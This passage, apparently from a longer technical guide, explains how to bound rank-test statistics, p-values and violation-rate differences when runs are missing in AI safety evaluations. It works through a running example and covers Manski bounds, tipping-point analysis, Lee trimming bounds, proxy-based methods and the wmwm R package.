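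Perolat and colleagues tested how often their method gives a decision on medical scans of an artificial brain. Their exposures were so short that the pixels took only nine distinct values, and they treated the order of tied pixels as unknown. In 1,000 pairs of image regions with nearly identical brightness, the ordinary test found a false difference in 253, while the bounded test always gave a p-value range from 0 to 1, which allows no decision. In 200 pairs of regions that did differ, the ordinary test missed the difference in 1.5%. The bounded test gave a decision in 33.5% of these pairs, and those decisions were all correct. When the researchers combined two or more exposures into each image, both tests found the difference in every pair. The scores here were imprecise rather than missing, but the trade-off is the same. The bounded test avoids false differences by often giving no decision,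 and better data make that less frequent.

### Why the error rate holds for any cause of missing runs

Suppose two models have the same distribution of scores. If no scores were missing, the ordinary WMW test on all the planned runs would give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. The evaluator can't calculate this complete-data p-value, but knows that it lies in the range of possible p-values. If the largest p-value in the range is below 0.05, the complete-data p-value must be too. An evaluator who uses the largest p-value therefore can't declare false differences more often than someone with complete data.

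This argument doesn't depend on why runs are missing. The Type I error rate stays at or below about 5% whether scores are missing because of a network outage, because a judge refuses to grade dangerous text, or because someone looked at all the scores and deleted the fifteen least favorable to the result they wanted.

This protection matters even when few runs are missing. Zeng, Adams and Bodenham (2024), in *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data*, show that when 5% of values are missing not at random, dropping or imputing them can push the Type I error rate towards 100% as the samples grow. Their test can compare several scores per run at once and detect any kind of difference between two distributions. It calculates p-values by repeatedly reshuffling the runs between the two samples. To allow for missing values, it compares the lowest possible value of the statistic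 before reshuffling with the highest possible value after each reshuffle. This can make the p-value too large but never too small, so the test controls the error rate by the same argument.

The guarantee requires the evaluator to know how many runs each model was supposed to have, since nm is part of the bound. It also requires that each missing run would have had a score, and that the ordinary test is valid for the complete data. For example, the ordinary WMW test ignores correlation between runs on the same item, and bounding the missing scores doesn't correct for that.

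The true error rate is usually far below 5%. Suppose two equally harmful models each lose 5 of 100 runs at random. That leaves 9,025 known pairs, and W' averages about 4,512 with a standard deviation of about 379. The evaluator still declares A more harmful only if W' exceeds 5,802, which is 3.4 standard deviations above that average. The test therefore wrongly declares either model more harmful in about one in 1,500 evaluations.

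However, the bound loses no power if A's missing runs really were less harmful than all of B's runs, and B's missing runs were more harmful than all of A's. W' then equals the W of the full test, so the evaluator declares A more harmful exactly as often as someone with complete data would. Any rule that made it easier to declare A more harmful would produce too many false differences in this case. Such an extreme pattern of missing runs is unlikely in most evaluations, and an evaluator with good reason to exclude it can state that reason and use a narrower range. That range depends on the stated reason as well as on the data.

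### Origins in experiments that stop early

Statisticians first calculated these bounds so that they could end an experiment as soon as the remaining observations could no longer change the decision. Zeng and colleagues credit Alling (1963) and Halperin and Ware (1974) with calculating the lowest and highest possible WMW statistics while data were still coming in.

Sobel (1966), in *On a Generalization of Wilcoxon's Rank Sum Test for Censored Data*, describes Alling's procedure for comparing how long two kinds of equipment last. The experimenter runs units of both kinds and stops as soon as the failures so far determine the result of the complete Wilcoxon test. Sobel applies the idea to a related statistic for experiments that end after a fixed number of failures.

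In Sobel's example, the experimenter tests six units of kind x and six of kind y, and plans to stop after six failures. The experimenter concludes that the kinds differ if the absolute value of the statistic is above 138, and sometimes if it is exactly 138. If the first three failures are x, x and y, the final value could be anywhere from −24 to 138, so the experimenter continues. If the fourth is y, the range shrinks to −24 to 72, so no sequence of remaining failures could show a difference, and the experimenter stops. When the two kinds of unit are equally durable, the experimenter using this rule stops after 3.3 failures on average instead of six.

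In *Early stopping in the two-sample problem for bounded random variables*, DeMets and Halperin (1982) ask when the result of a clinical trial's final t-test is already certain, given limits on the remaining patients' outcomes. They point out that the same calculation can show, at the end of a trial, whether missing values affect the significance test. However, a trial that is still running will eventually get most of its outstanding results, while a safety evaluator may never recover a crashed run. Equipment tests also provide more information than most evaluations with missing runs, because a unit that is still working will fail later than those that have already failed.

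Perolat and colleagues bounded the rank-sum form of the statistic for scores known only to lie within an interval. For a missing score, that interval is the whole scale. According to them, Denoeux and colleagues had earlier proposed approximating such bounds by random sampling, because the possible rankings quickly become too numerous to list. Perolat and colleagues showed that sorting the intervals' end points gives the exact bounds. They also showed that when these bounds fall on opposite sides of the statistic's average and each sample has at least ten values, the largest possible p-value is at least about 0.94, so reporting it as 1 makes no practical difference.

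The WMW test can miss a difference between two models with the same typical score if one model's scores vary much more than the other's. Zeng, Adams and Bodenham have since extended the approach to such differences in *Scale two-sample testing with arbitrarily missing data* (2025). They bound the Ansari-Bradley statistic, which uses ranks to compare how widely two samples vary. They combine that test with the worst-case WMW test and adjust the p-values for running both.

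### Running the test in R

*Performs Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test with Missing Data* (Zeng, Bodenham and Adams, 2024) documents version 1.0.0 of the wmwm package. Its one function, wmwm.test, takes a list of scores for each model. The evaluator enters each missing run as NA, R's standard code for a missing value. In the running example, A's list would have 95 scores and five NAs, and B's would have 90 scores and ten NAs. An evaluator who exports only the completed runs has to add the NAs back, because without them the function performs an ordinary test on the completed runs.

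The other inputs set the direction of the test, whether scores can tie, the ends of the scale, and how to calculate the p-value. By default, the function calculates an exact p-value by counting the possible rankings if both lists have fewer than 50 entries and no known scores tie. Otherwise it uses the normal approximation with a continuity correction, which moves W half a point towards nm/2 because W changes in steps.

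The main outputs are the range of W, the range of p-values, and the largest p-value in that range, which is used as the p-value for the test. For the small example with one missing run, the *wmwm* documentation shows W between 16 and 20 and an exact p-value between 0.016 and 0.190. The normal approximation gives 0.020 to 0.178. Both p-value ranges include values above and below 0.05, so the evaluator can't declare a difference at that level, even though every known score of A is higher than every score of B.

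According to RDocumentation's *wmwm.test*, if the known scores contain no ties, the function assumes by default that missing scores can't create any. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, a few known scores may all differ by chance, but a missing score could easily equal one of them. The evaluator should then set the function to allow ties and enter 0 and 100 as the limits of the scale. The function also leaves out any score entered as infinity, so an evaluator who codes crashed runs as infinitely harmful to give them the worst rank would instead drop them from the test.

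## Bounds for pass/fail results and graded scales

Most safety scores are pass/fail or lie on a short scale, so ties are common and a missing score can't fall outside the scale. If a run of model A is a violation, a missing run of model B can tie with it but can't be more harmful. This narrows the range of W. Ties also change the variance of W, so turning the range into a p-value takes more care than it does with continuous scores.

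### How the ends of the scale narrow the range

On a scale with a lowest and a highest possible score, the minimum of W may be higher than W'. If some of B's completed runs have the lowest score, A's missing runs cannot score below them, and each tie adds one half to W. Similarly, B's missing runs can at most tie with any of A's completed runs that have the highest score.

Zeng and colleagues account for these ties in their Proposition 5.5:

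W' + T1/2 ≤ W ≤ W' + (nm − n'm') − T2/2,

where

- T1 = B_low(n − n') + A_high(m − m');
- T2 = A_low(m − m') + B_high(n − n').

A_low and A_high are the numbers of A's completed runs with the lowest and highest possible scores, and B_low and B_high are the same counts for B. W' counts each tie between completed runs as one half. T1 is the number of unavoidable ties when the missing runs are as favorable to A as possible, and T2 is the number when they are as unfavorable as possible. If no completed run has the lowest or highest possible score, T1 and T2 are both zero and the range is the same as without ties.

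Accounting for the ends of the scale matters much more than accounting for ties. In one simulation, Zeng and colleagues compared two samples of counts, with averages of 1 and 4 and some values missing. Accounting only for ties gave almost the same power as the original test. Also accounting for the fact that counts can't be negative gave clearly more power.

The effect is largest on a pass/fail scale, because every completed run is at one end or the other. Each pair of a missing run and a completed one can then change W by one half instead of 1.

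### The range of W in the running example

Model A has 30 violations and 65 safe runs, with 5 runs missing. Model B has 10 violations and 80 safe runs, with 10 missing. Among the 8,550 known pairs, A's run is more harmful in 30 × 80 = 2,400, and the two runs tie in 30 × 10 + 65 × 80 = 5,500. Each tie counts as half, so W' = 2,400 + 2,750 = 5,150.

The tie terms are

- T1 = 80 × 5 + 30 × 10 = 700;
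- T2 = 65 × 10 + 10 × 5 = 700.

W therefore lies between 5,150 + 350 = 5,500 and 5,150 + 1,450 − 350 = 6,250. The table shows how much the 1,450 unknown pairs add to W at each bound.

| Unknown pairs | Number | Added at the lower end | Added at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing run of A, safe run of B | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Missing run of A, violation by B | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Violation by A, missing run of B | 300 | 150 | 300 |
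| Safe run of A, missing run of B | 650 | 0 | 325 |
| Both runs missing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,450 | 350 | 1,100 |

Filling in the missing runs confirms both bounds. If A's five missing runs were safe and B's ten were violations, A would have 30 violations in 100 runs and B would have 20. A's run would be more harmful in 30 × 80 = 2,400 pairs and tie in 30 × 20 + 70 × 80 = 6,200, which gives W = 5,500. If A's five were violations and B's ten were safe, A would have 35 violations and B would have 10. A's run would be more harmful in 35 × 90 = 3,150 pairs and again tie in 6,200, which gives W = 6,250.

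Proposition 5.5 is the version to use when calculating the range by hand, because the upper bound in Corollary 5.9 of the same paper is misprinted. The corollary omits a factor of one half and gets a sign wrong. For the running example, its formula gives an upper bound of 6,000, but W can reach 6,250.

The range is 750 wide, but it would be 1,450 wide if a missing score could fall outside the scale. The whole range is above 5,000, the value expected if the models were alike, but whether the difference is significant depends on the variance.

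### Why the extreme W may not give the extreme p-value

With continuous scores, the variance of W depends only on how many runs were planned for each model, so the range of W determines the largest and smallest p-values. With ties, the variance also depends on how many runs share each score, which the missing scores affect. A value of W inside the range can then have a more extreme p-value than either endpoint.

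Zeng and colleagues give an example with seven runs per model on a scale from 1 to 4. All of A's scores are known: three 1s, three 2s and one 3. Six of B's runs scored 3, and the seventh is missing. The p-values below use the normal approximation.

| B's missing score | W | Variance of W | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 51.8 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 51.8 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 48.9 | 0.0027 |
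| 4 | 3 | 52.6 | 0.0030 |

If the models were alike, W would average 24.5, so the most extreme value is 3. But W = 3.5, which results when a missing score is 3, gives the smallest p-value. Seven runs already have that score, and the larger tie reduces the variance enough to outweigh the slightly less extreme W.

In this example, only the smallest p-value isn't where expected, and it doesn't affect whether the evaluator declares a difference. The largest p-value does, and it can also be somewhere unexpected. Suppose all of B's runs score 2, many of A's score 0, and one run of A is missing. W is the same whether the missing run scores 0 or 1, because either score is below all of B's runs. However, a 0 adds to an existing tie and a 1 doesn't, so the variance and the p-value are larger with a 1. An evaluator who filled in only the lowest possible score would report a p-value that is slightly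 too small.

Checking every possible set of missing scores would solve the problem but could take a long time. Zeng and colleagues instead calculate the largest variance that W could have. New ties can only reduce the variance, so it is largest if the missing runs create none:

σ²max = nm(n + m + 1)/12 − nm/(12(n + m)(n + m − 1)) × the sum of (d³ − d),

where d is the number of *completed* runs that share a given score, and n and m are still the planned numbers.

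The evaluator calculates a p-value at each end of the range of W, using σmax both times, and takes the larger. If the two ends are on opposite sides of nm/2, there is no significant difference. The rule is safe because z is the distance of W from nm/2 divided by the standard deviation, so dividing the smallest possible distance by the largest possible standard deviation gives a z at least as close to zero as the true one. The smallest possible variance, which occurs if all the missing runs join the largest tied group, is needed only to find the smallest possible p-value.

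The price is some extra caution, since no single set of missing scores may produce both the smallest distance and the largest variance.

### The worst-case result for the running example

Among the completed runs, 40 are violations and 145 are safe. The sum of d³ − d is 3,112,440, and the largest variance is about 102,300, which gives a standard deviation of 320. The lower end of the range is 500 above 5,000, so z = 500/320 = 1.56. The p-value is 0.12, so the evaluator can't declare a difference at the 0.05 level.

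The rule is slightly too cautious here because a missing pass/fail run always ties with other runs. If A's missing runs were safe and B's were violations, there would be 50 violations and 150 safe runs in total. The variance would then be about 94,200, giving a z of 1.63 and a p-value of 0.10.

For pass/fail scores, this second p-value is the exact worst case. Starting from the lower end, each violation added to A or removed from B raises W further above nm/2, and that distance always grows by a larger proportion than the standard deviation can. An evaluator can therefore skip the largest-variance rule, count A's missing runs as safe and B's as violations, and run an ordinary test. If A still has the higher violation rate, the p-value from that test is the largest possible.

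| | W | Violation rates, A and B | p-value with own variance | p-value by the paper's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 5,500 | 30% and 20% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Upper end | 6,250 | 35% and 10% | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

The last column uses the largest variance at the lower end and the smallest at the upper end, so it gives the widest possible range of p-values. A one-sided test of whether A is more harmful isn't significant either, with a p-value of 0.052 in the exact worst case and 0.059 by the rule.

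Dropping the missing runs gave a p-value of 0.0007, so the conclusion about these models depends entirely on the fifteen missing runs. If A had committed 33 violations in its completed runs instead of 30, it would have been significantly more harmful even in the worst case, with a p-value of 0.046 by the rule. An evaluator who drops the missing runs would need only 21 violations to find a significant difference.

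Leaving out the ends of the scale would make the result much weaker. The range of W would start at 5,150 and the p-value would be 0.64. This happens in the wmwm package if the evaluator doesn't enter the limits of the scale, because they default to minus and plus infinity.

### A three-level scale

Suppose the judge grades the same runs 0 for safe, 1 for minor harm and 2 for severe harm. A completed 95 runs, of which 65 were safe, 20 had minor harm and 10 had severe harm. B completed 90, of which 80 were safe, 8 had minor harm and 2 had severe harm.

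A's ten severe runs are more harmful than 88 of B's and tie with 2, its twenty minor runs are more harmful than 80 and tie with 8, and its safe runs tie with 80. This gives W' = 890 + 1,680 + 2,600 = 5,170. Only scores of 0 and 2 are at the ends of the scale, so

- T1 = 80 × 5 + 10 × 10 = 500;
- T2 = 65 × 10 + 2 × 5 = 660.

W lies between 5,170 + 250 = 5,420 and 5,170 + 1,450 − 330 = 6,290. The largest standard deviation is 321, and the rule gives a p-value of 0.19.

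The extra level weakens the worst-case result, even though the judge now records more about each run. On the pass/fail scale, B's missing runs could at worst tie with A's 30 violations. With the extra level, they can be worse than the 20 that did only minor harm. Merging levels can narrow the range, but it hides the difference between minor and severe harm. Evaluators should choose the scale before they see the results, since the choice can affect the verdict.

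### The link to Manski's bounds

For pass/fail scores, the bounds on W are equivalent to bounds on the difference between the two violation rates. Let pA and pB be the violation rates over all planned runs. A's run is more harmful than B's in a share pA(1 − pB) of the pairs, and they tie in a share pA·pB + (1 − pA)(1 − pB). Counting ties as half and simplifying gives

W/nm − 1/2 = (pA − pB)/2.

At the lower end of the running example, W/nm is 0.55, so the rates differ by 10 percentage points. At the upper end it is 0.625, and they differ by 25 points. Manski's method gives the same limits for the difference in rates without using ranks.

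Manski's bounds for an average need only one step of algebra. Suppose a share q of the planned runs have a known score, with an average of μ, and the missing runs would have had an average of λ. The average over all planned runs is

qμ + (1 − q)λ.

The evaluator knows q and μ but not λ. If scores run from 0 to 1, λ must be between 0 and 1, so the overall average is between qμ and qμ + (1 − q). The width of this range, 1 − q, is the share of runs that are missing. On a scale from L to U, the width is that share multiplied by U − L.

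For A, q is 0.95 and μ is 30/95, which gives the earlier range of 30% to 35%. For B, q is 0.90 and μ is 10/90, which gives 10% to 20%. The range for the difference is 15 percentage points wide, which is the sum of the two missing shares.

Comparing ranks is equivalent to comparing averages only for pass/fail scores. On the three-level scale, A's average harm exceeds B's by 0.08 to 0.38. Unlike the range of W, this range depends on counting severe harm exactly twice as much as minor harm.

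*Statistical Inference for Interval Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2009) applies the same bounds to a survey that asked American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs in the next year. Of 3,860 people, 172 refused to answer, and the others gave an average of 14.8%. Filling in 0% for everyone who refused gives an average of 14.1%, and filling in 100% gives 18.6%. The missing answers can raise the average more than they can lower it because it is close to the bottom of the scale. Most harm scores are also close to the bottom, so a missing run can usually make a model look much worse but only slightly better.

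The main objection to such bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces this objection to William Cochran. In 1954 Cochran and two other statisticians suggested a worst-case analysis for surveys with missing answers, but by 1977 he considered the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range correctly describes what the data can support, and that researchers who narrow it with an assumption they can't defend claim more certainty than they have. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes an approach that partly answers Cochran. Researchers first report the range from the data alone, then add assumptions and report how far each one narrows it.

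Cochran's objection is strongest when many runs are missing or the models' scores are close. In the running example, the bounds are narrow enough to show that A has the higher violation rate in these 100 runs per model, but too wide to show that the difference is significant.

### Adding sampling error to the range

If the evaluator wants to know how the models would differ over many more runs of the same kind, sampling error adds uncertainty beyond the range of 10 to 25 points. Manski stresses that more runs reduce only the sampling error.

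A confidence interval can cover both by extending the range at each end. At the lower end, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the standard error of their difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or 6.1 points. At the upper end, the rates are 35% and 10%, and the standard error is 5.6 points. Statisticians disagree about how many standard errors to add because the interval can have two aims.

Horowitz and Manski proposed in 2000 that the interval should have a 95% chance of containing the *whole* range, from the lowest to the highest possible difference. One simple version adds 1.96 standard errors at each end, as in an ordinary confidence interval. In the running example, this interval runs from −1.9 to 36.0 points.

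Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, argue that researchers often need less than this. They propose an interval with a 95% chance of containing the *true difference*, wherever in the range it lies. If the range is wide compared with the sampling error, the true difference can be close to only one end, so the interval can realistically miss it on only one side. The full 5% chance of error can go to that side, so the interval needs to extend only 1.645 standard errors beyond each end of the range.

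However, 1.645 is too small when few runs are missing. With none missing, the range shrinks to a single number and the interval can miss on either side, so adding 1.645 standard errors gives only 90% coverage. The interval would also become shorter if a few runs went missing, as though losing data made the estimate more precise. Imbens and Manski therefore use a multiplier c that solves

Φ(c + Δ/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

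where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the width of the range and s is the larger of the two standard errors. If Δ is zero, c is 1.96, and as Δ/s grows, c falls to 1.645. In the running example, Δ/s is 15/6.1 = 2.5, which is already enough to bring c down to 1.645. If each model had lost only one run, c would be about 1.8.

The table shows both intervals for the running example and for an evaluation ten times as large with the same shares of violations and missing runs.

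| A's violation rate minus B's, in points | 100 runs per model | 1,000 runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Range from missing runs alone | 10 to 25 | 10 to 25 |
| 95% interval for the true difference | just below 0 to 34.3 | 6.8 to 27.9 |
| 95% interval for the whole range | −1.9 to 36.0 | 6.2 to 28.5 |

With 100 runs per model, even the shorter interval narrowly includes zero. With 1,000, both intervals exclude zero, and most of their remaining width comes from the missing runs. Running more items would therefore let the evaluator conclude that A is less safe. To estimate the difference much more precisely, the evaluator would have to recover missing runs or make an assumption about them.

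Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's method relies on an unstated assumption that the estimate of the range's width is unusually accurate when the true range is very narrow. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, explains that most bounds for missing data meet this condition, because the estimated upper bound can never fall below the estimated lower bound. This is true of the violation rates here, since the estimated width is the sum of two missing shares. The condition may fail for bounds that combine several assumptions, and Stoye offers another interval for those cases.

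Which interval to use depends on whether the evaluator cares about the true difference or the range itself. Stoye sees a case for both, but leans towards covering the true value when people decline to answer a survey question, because each person usually has an answer. A withheld safety score is similar, since the run has a definite result. It is less clear that a run that crashed halfway has a true score, because the model never finished the task. The evaluator would first have to define that score, for example as the result the run would have had without the crash.

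## Narrower bounds from stated assumptions and from reruns

In the worst case for the running example, all five of A's missing runs were safe and all ten of B's were violations. Only 11% of B's completed runs were violations, so many evaluators would find this hard to believe.

Economists make the same complaint about worst-case bounds. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) studied whether the American training programme Job Corps raised wages. Four years later, more than 40% of the young people in the study had no job and so no wage to compare. Filling in the highest and lowest wages for them gave bounds of −0.75 and +0.80 on the effect on log wages. Lee calls some of the effects in this range arguably implausible.

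An evaluator can narrow the range by making an assumption about the missing runs or by collecting new runs. The error rate then no longer holds for every possible cause of missing runs, but only if the assumption is true or the new runs are a fair substitute for the lost ones. Evaluators should therefore choose the method before seeing the scores and also report the worst-case range.

### How bad the missing runs would have to be

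A tipping-point analysis identifies which outcomes for the missing runs would overturn the result. In the running example, A's missing runs could include 0 to 5 violations and B's could include 0 to 10, giving 66 combinations. A is significantly more harmful in 61 of them. The table gives the p-values around the tipping point.

| Violations in A's 5 missing runs | 8 violations in B's 10 | 9 in B's 10 | 10 in B's 10 |
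|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.038 |

To overturn the result, at least nine of B's ten missing runs must have been violations, and at most two of A's five. How plausible that is depends on why the runs are missing. If a network outage stopped B's runs, nine or more violations would be very unlikely. Even if each missing run had a 50% chance of being a violation, that would happen only about 1% of the time. But if the judge refused to grade B's most dangerous answers, all ten could easily be violations. The count of 5 combinations in 66 isn't a probability, because the combinations aren't equally likely.

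*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Horowitz and Manski (1995) with the first formal definition of such a threshold. Their *breakdown point* is the largest departure from an assumption at which a conclusion still holds.

*Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) measures the departure by a single number, δ, the share of missing outcomes that are given the worst possible value. It assumes that the rest have the same average as the observed outcomes. If δ is 0, the missing outcomes don't bias the result, and if δ is 1, the range is the full worst case. The tipping value δ* is the smallest δ at which the confidence interval includes zero. In the paper's survey experiment, δ* was only 0.07 at the 10% significance level, so a small departure was enough to make the result statistically insignificant. In the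 running example, δ* is about 0.8 at the 5% level.

A tipping point shows what readers would have to believe to reject a result, though it doesn't make the result significant. Readers can check that belief against the logs.

### A cap on how far missing scores can differ

An evaluator may be willing to say in advance that missing runs are at most, say, twice as likely as completed runs to be violations. A *density-ratio limit* applies a cap Γ of this kind to every possible score y:

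1/Γ ≤ P(score = y, if missing) / P(score = y, if completed) ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, missing and completed runs have the same distribution of scores. As Γ grows, the range approaches the worst case. For pass/fail scores, let μ be the violation rate among a model's completed runs and λ the rate among its missing runs. The cap then limits λ to

max(μ/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − μ)) ≤ λ ≤ min(Γμ, 1 − (1 − μ)/Γ).

| Cap Γ | A's violation rate if missing | B's violation rate if missing | Difference over all planned runs, in points |
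|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 11% | 20.5 |
| 2 | 16% to 63% | 6% to 22% | 18.6 to 22.6 |
| 4 | 8% to 83% | 3% to 44% | 16.0 to 23.9 |
| 6 | 5% to 89% | 2% to 67% | 13.6 to 24.2 |
| No cap | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 10 to 25 |

The difference stops being significant at a cap of about 6. The cap multiplies the completed runs' violation rates, and this calculation allows for sampling error in those rates.

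The same cap also limits how strongly a score can affect a run's odds of going missing. B lost 10 runs and completed 90, so the overall odds of a run going missing are 1 to 9. With a cap of 2, the odds for a violation are at most 2 to 9, an 18% chance. Evaluators may find this version easier to judge, since they often know more about crashes and refusals than about the scores they lost. Coppock and colleagues cite related work from 2013 by Peter Aronow and Donald Lee (not the Lee of the Job Corps study), who bounded averages by limiting each unit's probability of entering the sample.

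The cap fails when some scores appear only among the missing runs. If a judge refuses to grade any severely harmful answer, none of the completed runs has a severe score. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the cap implies that none of the missing runs was severe either. A judge that skips only violations causes a similar problem, because safe runs then never go missing, and no finite Γ is consistent with that.

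A weaker assumption specifies only the direction of the bias. Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023) study this as one way to narrow bounds on missing outcomes. If each model's missing runs are at least as harmful on average as its completed runs, A's rate exceeds B's by 11.6 to 23.9 points. This hardly helps, because B's missing runs could still all be violations, and the p-value at the lower end is about 0.06. If the missing runs are at most as harmful on average, the range is 18.9 to 21.6 points, and the difference is clearly significant. An evaluator might defend this second assumption for crashes that stop an agent before it can do harm, but not for a judge's refusals.

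### Lee's trimming bounds

Lee narrows the range by assuming that one treatment can only make outcomes more likely to be observed. In an evaluation where A completes more runs than B, this *monotonicity* assumption means every item that completes under B also completes under A. The comparison then covers only the items that complete under both models.

B's completed runs are all on such items. A's completed runs also include some on items that B fails to complete. If q_A and q_B are the shares of planned runs that the two models complete, the share of A's completed runs that don't belong in the comparison is

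(q_A − q_B)/q_A.

In the running example, the share to trim is 0.05/0.95, or 5 of A's 95 completed runs. If the evaluator doesn't know which five to remove, they could all be violations or all be safe. Removing five violations leaves 25 in 90 runs, or 27.8%, and removing five safe runs leaves 30 in 90, or 33.3%. B's rate is 11.1%, so A's rate is 16.7 to 22.2 percentage points higher. At the lower end, the p-value is about 0.01, allowing for uncertainty in that share.

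The Job Corps study shows how much this assumption can narrow a range. After four years, Lee's method ruled out wage effects below −3.7% and above 11.2%. At week 90, the estimated range was only 4.2% to 4.3%, even though 54% of wages were missing.

The width of Lee's bounds depends on the difference between the two completion rates, not on how many runs are missing. If both models lose 10% of their runs, there is nothing to trim, and the method gives the same answer as dropping the missing runs. This is true even if A lost only violations and B lost only safe runs. Monotonicity allows that case only if the two models fail on exactly the same items.

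Lee calls monotonicity fundamentally untestable when the data show only each person's treatment, outcome and whether the outcome was observed, because each person receives only one treatment. Evaluators can check it when both models attempt every item, as they usually do. If B completed an item and A didn't, the assumption was false for those runs. Otherwise, the evaluator can identify the five extra runs and leave them out, which gives a single number between 16.7 and 22.2 instead of a range. Trimming is most useful when a developer publishes only totals, or when the two models attempt different items drawn from the same pool.

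The assumption suits failures caused by the items themselves, such as prompts that exceed B's length limit but not A's. It doesn't suit random crashes, because if separate network outages stop 5% of A's runs and 10% of B's, A will fail to complete about 5% of the items that B completes.

Even a violation of this size can put the true value outside Lee's range. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) gives an example where 2.5% of the population break the assumption and the true effect is 0, but Lee's bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46. Okamoto replaces the assumption with the weaker one that at least a share ϑ of the units that would be observed without the treatment would also be observed with it, and that whether a unit stays observed doesn't depend on its outcomes. With ϑ = 0.95, the bounds in the example become −0.04 to 1.53, which include the true effect.

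In the running example, Okamoto's method keeps a share ϑq_B/q_A of A's completed runs. With ϑ = 0.95, it keeps 85.5 of the 95, and the range widens from 16.7–22.2 points to 12.9–24.0. A lower ϑ would make little difference, because A lost only five runs and so must have completed at least 85 (94%) of the 90 items that B completed.

Lee also describes a method by Zhang and Rubin that does not assume monotonicity. It trims up to (1 − q_B)/q_A of A's completed runs and up to (1 − q_A)/q_B of B's, and requires q_A + q_B > 1. In the running example, it removes ten runs of A and five of B, and the difference is between 11.8 and 29.4 points. This range is wider than the worst-case range for all planned runs because the evaluator no longer knows which items complete under both models.

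The direction of the assumption can also vary between kinds of items. For example, A may crash more often on long prompts and B on coding tasks. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) lets known characteristics determine the direction, and finds that assuming a single direction for everyone fails in Lee's Job Corps data. An evaluator could likewise trim each category of items separately, but only if the categories are large enough. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* warns that a group with no completed runs for one of the treatments has no valid bounds, and that many small groups can make the combined result very noisy. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (Samii, Wang and Zhou, 2025) instead uses a machine-learning method to adjust for many characteristics at once.

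Lee's bounds can still be wide when completion rates differ a lot. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment in which the estimated effect on one pass/fail outcome was +15 percentage points. Trimming 29% of the control group gave bounds of −10 to +31 points, and the paper advises extra caution because monotonicity was less clear-cut for that task.

Lee's target also differs from the worst-case target because it includes only items that complete under both models. It leaves out any item that made either model crash, and those items may be the most dangerous. The range of 16.7 to 22.2 points does not measure how the models would compare on them.

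### Evidence from partial transcripts

The log of a missing run often contains evidence about its score, which may be the first part of a crashed run or a complete answer that the judge refused to grade. An evaluator could use this evidence to guess the score, but *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require accurate guesses.

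They use a *weak shadow variable*, a proxy for the score. The evaluator can record this proxy for every run. Among runs with the same true score and the same known characteristics, the proxy must not depend on whether the score is missing. For example, violations with a missing score must be as likely to get a given proxy value as violations with a known score.

Suppose the evaluator asks a language model whether the agent had agreed to the harmful request by its fifth step. The answer is yes for 8 of B's 10 known violations and for 8 of its 80 safe runs. It is also yes for 3 of B's 10 missing runs. If λ is the violation rate among the missing runs, the assumption implies

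0.8λ + 0.1(1 − λ) = 0.3,

so λ = 0.29. About three of the ten missing runs would have been violations, and B's rate over all 100 runs would be about 13% instead of anywhere from 10% to 20%.

A yes/no proxy can give a single answer here because the score also has only two values. In general, there is one equation for each value f of the proxy:

sum over all scores y of α(f, y) × w(y) = β(f).

Here α(f, y) is the share of planned runs that completed with proxy value f and score y, β(f) is the share that are missing and have proxy value f, and w(y) is the unknown odds that a run with score y goes missing. If the score scale has more levels than the proxy, many sets of odds may fit. Chen and colleagues use linear programming to find the lowest and highest average score those odds allow. An uninformative proxy doesn't narrow this range or make it wrong.

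The researchers tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5. Language models played the customers and gave the probability that each would leave a rating, and the researchers used these probabilities to choose which ratings to hide. Without a proxy, the range for the mean rating was 2.05 points wide on average. With proxies produced by language models, it was 0.23. Yes/no questions gave the narrowest ranges, at 0.16. Chen and colleagues recommend asking factual questions from a neutral auditor's viewpoint, such as whether the service agent resolved the problem. Prompts that imitated a particular customer could predict the rating better, but they were also more likely to pick up traits that affected whether the customer left one.

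In that experiment, the proxy model could read every conversation in full. A crashed run has a shorter transcript, so a question such as "did the agent do anything harmful?" will get fewer yes answers for missing violations than for completed ones, and the evaluator would underestimate the number of missing violations. A question about the first five steps avoids this problem only for runs that lasted that long.

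The assumption can also fail when a judge refuses to grade dangerous text, because the most explicit violations may be both the easiest for the proxy to detect and the most likely to make the judge refuse. Chen and colleagues allow for such failures by letting the odds that a run with a given score is missing vary with its proxy value, by a factor of up to e^ρ from the overall odds for that score. With a factor of 2 in the example, B's ten missing runs could include anywhere from 1.4 to 4.5 violations.

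Sampling error also matters, because ten missing runs are a very small sample. If nine of them had received a yes, the equation would give an impossible violation rate of 114%. The researchers' estimator allows for this by letting the equations hold only approximately and penalizing any deviation.

### Why retrying until a run completes can preserve the bias

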